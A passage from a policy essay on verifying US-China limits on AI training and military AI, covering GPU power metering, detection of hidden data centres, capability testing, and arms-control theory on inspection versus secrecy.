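Researchers began testing some of these ideas on real hardware in 2026. One question was how much hidden work a power meter could rule out. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia's A100 chips and found that a meter alone ruled out very little. Some kinds of arithmetic use much more energy than others, so the same reading fits very different amounts of work. In the worst case the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's normal capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because some arithmetic also runs faster.)

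The limit fell to about 6% when the inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions. This would be a big improvement, but 6% of a month at the 10,000-chip site is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, still more than a banned run would need. The 6% is a cautious upper limit, so a real cheat might not be able to hide that much.

It may be easier to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23 hours of activity. Software learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training amid permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

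These are impressive results for a single chip running a very small model. If each of 10,000 chips raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. But the rate is based on only one alarm, and inspectors might reduce the number of false alarms by combining readings from many chips. The method also needs an accurate recording of permitted work for comparison. If the recording is faulty, the method can fail, sometimes without any sign. Two earlier tests that Kimpson cites recognised training 97% and 98% of the time, but did much worse against some attempts to disguise it.

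Other projects aim to monitor whole sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes how to detect a large training job from the regular rhythm in a data centre's electricity use, though the method has so far been tried only on simulated data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enter and leave a cluster, without using any processor that both sides would have to trust. Both methods apply only to sites that inspectors know about.

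American and Chinese officials would also have to trust the equipment, and neither government is likely to accept a meter that the other built alone. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, who include Western and Chinese researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop such tools in a way both would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

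### Checking what a model can do

An agreement that limits abilities might forbid models that can break into protected networks unaided. Inspectors would have to test a model without being able to steal it, and without its owner learning the questions in advance. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and releases only the score. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use. Nvidia already sells chips with such an area, though it may not be secure enough against a determined state.

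Even with perfect security, weak elicitation could make the test understate the model's capabilities, and the owner could give the model better tools or further training after the inspectors had left. A fingerprint would reveal the further training but not the better tools. A rival would also learn from the score how strong the model was, which makes a close race more dangerous in some of the formal models.

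### Looking for undeclared sites

The table below uses the draft's assumptions about how fast an H100 works.

| Number of H100s | Approximate power | What outsiders can see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A site that is very hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
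| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | 26 kilowatts, with cooling | Almost nothing | 2 years |

The draft's limit is therefore so low that a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed it in under two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could stay secret if its owner deliberately hid it. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit is lowered.

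Electricity records could narrow the search for hidden AI chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 chips with their cooling use as much power as about 20 American homes. They also use it day and night, which few businesses do. Among 796 larger buildings in one sample, only six had such a steady load. Utilities have found hidden users of about this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at perhaps 4,000 sites. The power company cut the thefts by more than 80% by comparing readings from different points on its network.

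Chips that share a large building's electricity supply would be much harder to find, so inspectors would have to visit many buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 visits a year across the United States, roughly as many as the federal workplace safety agency makes. If each team made three visits a week, or about 150 a year, this would require around 200 teams.

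Parshall is mainly concerned with private companies or groups hiding from their own government, but a government that was itself cheating could falsify the electricity records. State-owned companies run most of China's grid, so American inspectors would need their own meters on it or have to rely on satellites and spies.

Suspicious inspectors might ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. In the draft, a council approves these visits. It starts with only two members, the United States and China, and its decisions generally require both to agree. Unless other provisions override this, either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

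### Whistleblowers and interviews

Anyone who works on a secret project might reveal it. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know about it, and 18% if 20 do. Whistleblowers, like satellites, are more likely to expose a large project than a small one.

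The odds that staff will expose a secret programme depend on how loyal or frightened they are. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly in civilian institutes, although it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. Western governments did not understand the programme's scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors and no safe way for staff to report a violation, so a better-designed treaty might have exposed the programme sooner.

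Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. But the researcher's own government could supervise the interview, and few people would admit to a secret project in front of its officials. Interviews are probably more useful for spotting inconsistencies between several people's accounts than for getting a confession.

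### What falling costs do to the limits

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The newer estimate by Ho and colleagues is a factor of six. The next table shows how long an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began.

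| Years after the treaty begins | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours |

Even at the slower rate, the run would need less than the reporting threshold of 10²² operations after a little over four years, so training such a model would no longer break any of the draft's limits on computing.

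Some of this may have happened already. In September 2026 the company Magic said it had matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with a training run of about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Under the draft, Magic would have needed the inspectors' approval, but the run would have been well below the threshold for the ban. 16 H100s could have completed it in under four months if the model fitted into their memory. Less than a year earlier, the draft had set that threshold slightly below the computing used for V3, an older and weaker DeepSeek model.

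Scher and colleagues expected this problem. Their draft treaty lets its technical director lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which both governments must agree to keep them down. It also bans research that would make training much more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that few people can do such research today and that they need computing power to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something to monitor. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But AI systems already do a growing share of this work, and inspectors cannot interview them as they would people.

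A higher limit would be much easier to police. Other proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Parshall calculates that completing a run of 10²⁷ within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of power, which satellites should be able to detect. But Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a ban at 10²⁷ would not have stopped them.

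### Why military use is harder to check

Even a perfect system for policing large training runs would miss most of the AI in weapons. Training a standard network to recognise objects in images takes a few times 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times below the draft's reporting threshold. A single H100 could do it in hours. The finished software runs on a small processor inside a drone rather than in a data centre.

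Larger military systems such as Maven use frontier models in data centres, so a treaty could cover how developers train those models, but covering how armies use them would be much harder. A sensor might distinguish training from answering questions, but a model ranking targets probably draws power in much the same way as one summarising emails. The fingerprint method could show which model an army was running, but not what the army had asked it.

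The draft is also weakest at military sites. It allows more automated methods and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all. Its authors still want enough checks to rule out banned training. But if Beijing wanted to hide a training run, a military data centre would be an obvious place, and Washington could say the same of itself. (Whether either government would let inspectors in at all is a separate problem.)

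The human role in a strike is even harder to verify, though partial evidence is possible. Command systems could record who approved each strike, when, and what they had seen. An army could give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records without revealing their contents. If the two later disagreed about an incident, the army could open the relevant record, and the rival could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it since.

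Such a log would be good evidence of what the recording system received that day. It could show that an officer had 12 minutes to review a target rather than 12 seconds, but not whether the officer thought about it. An army could also leave strikes out of the log or run a second system without one. The army would probably also refuse to disclose a record that revealed how it found the target.

The United States and China could learn about each other's military AI by watching exercises. European states have for decades invited foreign observers to their largest manoeuvres, and the two countries could do the same for exercises with drones. If the drones kept finding moving targets after the organisers had jammed every radio link, observers would know that the drones could choose targets on their own. If the drones stopped, observers would learn much less, because the army might have switched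 that function off during the exercise.

The easiest agreement to verify would limit hardware and ignore software. In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with missiles that could carry several warheads, because nobody could count the warheads from outside. Under the counting rules in the SALT II treaty of 1979, once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them.

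A drone treaty could use the same rule. Once observers had seen one drone of a type attack without an operator, all drones of that type would count towards a limit on autonomous weapons, whatever software they carried. Inspectors would only have to count airframes. But missiles had to fly to be tested, whereas an army can test much of a drone's software on a computer and keep the type out of the count. The rule would also work better for large jet drones, which are few and need airfields or launchers, than for small ones that a factory can make by the thousand.

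## Why states resist inspection, and the case for accepting it

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed it. They needed to search the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the office that ran his personal security, which had also concealed the programmes. The CIA had got agents into earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

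Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that many attempts to limit weapons fail because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war. An agreement needs a level of openness that avoids both dangers, and often there isn't one. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a government can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access.

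### The least openness that works and the most that is safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the state gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. S is the most its rival can offer for compliance, which the state loses once its cheating is discovered.

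Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. Inspectors then have to detect at least 39% of attempts if λ is 10%, and at least 94% if λ is 20%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

How much inspection a state can safely allow depends on what inspectors learn besides whether it is complying with the deal. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned in an attack or an arms race. The other state can foresee this, so it refuses that much access.

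If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon was. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response as one that armed openly, so the agreement would leave neither side worse off. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an example of a deal that became possible when inspection became less intrusive. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections at any missile site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The final treaty used a factory sensor that showed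 whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an AI agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any very large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. To check compliance, inspectors might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and records of each computing job. They could also learn from this data how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work.

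The next table uses the formula above. It assumes that a hidden training run is twice as likely as a hidden missile programme to succeed between checks, because a training run takes weeks and a missile programme takes years.

| | Missile treaty | Rule on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check | 10% | 20% |
| Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | 39% | 94% |
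| Highest detection rate a state can safely allow | 60% | 60% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes, between 39% and 60% | No |

These numbers are invented, and no government could calculate the real ones with any precision. The historical evidence is better. Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in Iraq, in the Cold War and in the talks between the world wars. In those talks, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases they studied. The trade-off also matters only if both sides want a deal, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that today's nuclear rivals don't seem to want one.

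### Where AI falls on two scales

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies, and rates 24 military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one. If they can't, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might pick up.

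| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on spying or on limited visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: close inspection, which states accept | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: almost no deals |

Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But governments have let inspectors into nuclear plants because an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Other technologies are also hard to classify, but armies and companies use them everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because inspectors would have to look closely at those uses.

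How easy a technology is to classify can change over time. Satellites were fairly easy to classify in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, because a spacecraft able to repair satellites could also wreck them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They scored only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so the last two rows below extend their method. The second also splits a category they treat as one.

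| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Rarely | Very widely, in armies and on farms |
| Large jet drones | Usually | Almost only in armed forces |
| Data centres | They can see the building but not its purpose | Very widely |
| Frontier models | No, since one model can summarise contracts and rank targets | More widely than any of the others |

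Politics and engineering both affect the first scale. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreigners find a country's technology harder to assess when its civilian and military industries overlap and the state directs its companies. He says this is partly why Washington moved from blocking sales to particular Chinese military users to blocking sales of advanced chips to the whole country. He studied only one case. The argument now applies to the United States too, since the Pentagon rents the same models that American offices use.

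States can avoid part of this problem by limiting a technology regardless of its use. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, but no country would have given up its lorries. A cap on the size of training runs works in the same way: inspectors would not need to know whether a run was for the army or a drug company, but the cap would restrict both.

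In an essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable. Members would run it on separate hardware or isolated networks, or give it a digital watermark that inspectors could check. The United States is moving in the opposite direction, having ordered that its military be given commercial models within 30 days. Making military AI recognisable would also show an enemy what to attack.

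### What openness could achieve

Openness can stop a rival from assuming the worst. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use international nuclear inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But, according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also saw that the inspectors could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack. This argument works only if the truth is reassuring, and the truth about American software for finding China's mobile missiles might not be.

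Coe and Vaynman's main point in favour of inspection is that it makes a promise believable whatever the other side's motives. Saddam's claim to have disarmed was true, but it was useless to him because nobody could check it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reply that nobody could check a promise about AI, since the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. They are right about how people use models, but less convincing about hardware, because inspectors can count chips. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.)

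Inspection could also allow limits that neither side would accept on trust. Scher and colleagues base their proposed halt to superintelligence research on this argument, and the missile treaty shows that inspection can work between enemies. Daley replies that a state expecting its lead to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival. His rule on declaring training runs would therefore appeal mainly to governments that expect a long contest with no final winner.

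### What openness could cost

States and companies both fear losing secrets. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Chemical companies also wanted to protect trade secrets, but they pressed for limits on what inspectors could see, and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons provides for inspections. AI companies could ask for similar limits, but they have more to hide because their most valuable secrets are in the data centres that inspectors would want to examine.

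A related fear is that inspection would help the country that is behind catch up. Dodge and Hochberg think that China, which trails in models and chips, would use an agreement to slow the Americans down and learn from them. They cite President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme, which shared nuclear technology and training that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

But that programme shared technology on purpose. An inspector who counts chips does not learn how to train a model, and Chinese companies have probably learned more by questioning Claude through fake accounts than they would from an inventory of chips. Detailed logs are riskier because they could reveal how fast a laboratory runs experiments. The argument also assumes that the United States is always ahead, but in September 2025 Pentagon officials did not believe it was ahead in drones.

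Inspection may also give false assurance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, argues that Washington is reluctant to accuse others of violations because it wants to save the agreement, so it keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. Scher and Thiergart, who favour verification, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

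Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, but in that case other governments knew about the violations and chose not to act. Neither better nor worse inspection would have solved that problem. The practical answer is to keep spying on a country that has agreed to inspections, and to decide in advance what the penalty for a violation will be.

The last objection is that a state might learn from inspections that it is losing and do something desperate. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, compares a China facing decisive defeat in AI to Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States despite poor prospects. Some formal race models support a related worry about rivals who discover that they are close. Secrecy is not a safe alternative, because a frightened government may imagine that the gap is larger than it is. A better reply is that inspectors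 can confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without reporting how good the model is. Mueller adds that a leading state should avoid exaggerating what its AI could do in a war.

### Why China prefers to stay opaque

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, sets out the official position that each country should decide what to disclose about its nuclear weapons according to its own conditions. It adds that at present "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". China's main example of such openness is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A foreign planner would probably prefer to know how many missiles China has, because China could change its promise quickly.

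China accepts some forms of verification. It supports an internationally verified ban on producing material for nuclear weapons and hosts certified monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban. Both measures would reveal much less about its existing forces than a count of its warheads would.

In *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains this position more frankly than the government does. Wu writes that China has always been the weaker side and has often seen arms control as a way for stronger powers to hold it back. By the time the nuclear powers agreed to a complete test ban in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, so China froze its disadvantage by signing. Beijing therefore prioritizes building up its forces and keeping them secret over reassuring others.

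Secrecy protects a weaker state because a small nuclear force is easier to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. The same could apply to AI. If the PLA's targeting software depended on a few data centres, or stopped working under jamming, inspectors might find out. Chinese officials could also see a cap on training runs as another test ban, written by the country that had already trained the best models.

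Wu thinks the policy should change as China grows stronger. China's warhead stockpile more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, and he wants Beijing to put more weight on the shared interest in avoiding war. In an earlier article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he recommends that Beijing learn from the regular talks and military openness of the Cold War. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will agree until they are sure their missiles could survive a first strike, and he wants Washington to help by restraining its forces.

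Wu is writing about nuclear weapons, and China's position in AI is less clearly weak. If its models are only months behind, China has less to hide about them than about its chips. Still, official policy has changed little. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that the 2025 document pays more attention to AI but avoids commitments on transparency.

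This complicates Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China is eager for AI arms control. Beijing does want a say in the rules, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But a government that wants rules may not want foreigners checking whether it follows them.

### The range of American views

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any agreement with Beijing. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software and skilled people, and to move as fast as possible. In their view, treaties bind only countries with independent courts, so Americans would obey an agreement's limits and the Chinese Communist Party would not.

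Scher and colleagues, at the other end, want both countries to stop well short of superintelligence and admit each other's inspectors. The two groups disagree mainly about which danger is worse. A treaty that China might break is not worth having if the greatest danger is China having better AI. But if the greatest danger is an AI that nobody can control, even an imperfect treaty may be worth having, because a state that cheats also endangers itself.

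The Trump administration is somewhere in between. It has accepted a dialogue and a channel for incidents, neither of which involves on-site inspection. AMC Insights (2026), a series published at Uppsala University in Sweden, draws a compatible conclusion from the history of arms control, suggesting that AI agreements are most feasible when they start with lighter checks instead of intrusive ones.

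Any treaty with mutual inspections would also bring Chinese inspectors to California. Anthropic redacted much of what METR's team found, even though the team was invited, and would be unlikely to be more open with a Chinese official.

### Do privacy-preserving checks help?

Engineers hope to avoid the trade-off with checks that reveal only whether a state is complying, such as fingerprints of a model's saved copies. In the training-run example, a method that raised the highest safe detection rate from 60% to 97% would make a deal possible. The factory sensor of 1987 is a good precedent because it did something similar for missiles.

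Such a check needs what Daley calls "filterability", which means the inspected state must be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this approach works for a whole inspection system facing a hostile intelligence service.

He also warns that better AI makes harmless data more revealing. A monthly report of how many chips were working might mean little today, but a rival with a future model might combine it with satellite photographs, job advertisements and electricity records to work out when a laboratory was preparing something important. A state therefore has to worry about what its rival will be able to infer from stored data in five years. If this risk lowered the safe rate in the example from 97% to 90%, the deal would be impossible again.

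These checks ease the trade-off for narrow questions, such as whether a declared run was genuine. They help much less with broad ones, such as whether a country has any undeclared data centres, because inspectors would still have to search for them. They also shift some of the distrust from the inspectors to whoever built the equipment. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about neutral inspectors, who could in theory solve the problem but may include spies, as some did in Iraq.

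Technology also can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismologists did not set either number. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI treaty will always be able to describe a cluster of chips that inspectors might miss. Daley recommends that both countries test verification methods together before negotiations begin, so that they start with agreed error rates.

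### Could one state gain by disclosing alone?

Coe and Vaynman leave this possibility out of their model. They assume that a government will already have released any information that helps it, with or without a treaty.

States sometimes resist inspection to avoid embarrassment. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership looked into its generals' objections to inspection and concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Letting inspectors see these would embarrass the army without weakening the country. The Pentagon and the PLA probably classify some information about AI for the same reason.

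Disclosure can help a state when its rival is arming out of fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, most of the benefit came from making just one side's motives public. China already discloses a little about its missiles. In September 2024 it notified other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, which had almost no downside for China and made a misunderstanding less likely.

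The best facts to disclose about AI are those that would reassure a rival without helping it fight. The United States could publish what an officer must see before approving a target proposed by software. China could say which decisions the PLA will never give to a machine. Either could describe how it tests military AI before using it. Perry World House notes that commercial testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to refer to than a secret programme. Test scores, the locations of military data centres and flaws in foreign networks should stay secret, since a rival could use them.

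A government acting alone would struggle to be believed. Mueller warns that foreign audiences give more weight to actions than to words and notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. He mentions the more drastic option of leaving one's own data centres open to attack so that a rival has less to fear, but doubts that this would be easy in the United States, where private companies own most data centres. Neither side can count on the other to follow its example. The United States has published its defence budgets for decades without persuading Beijing to respond in kind.
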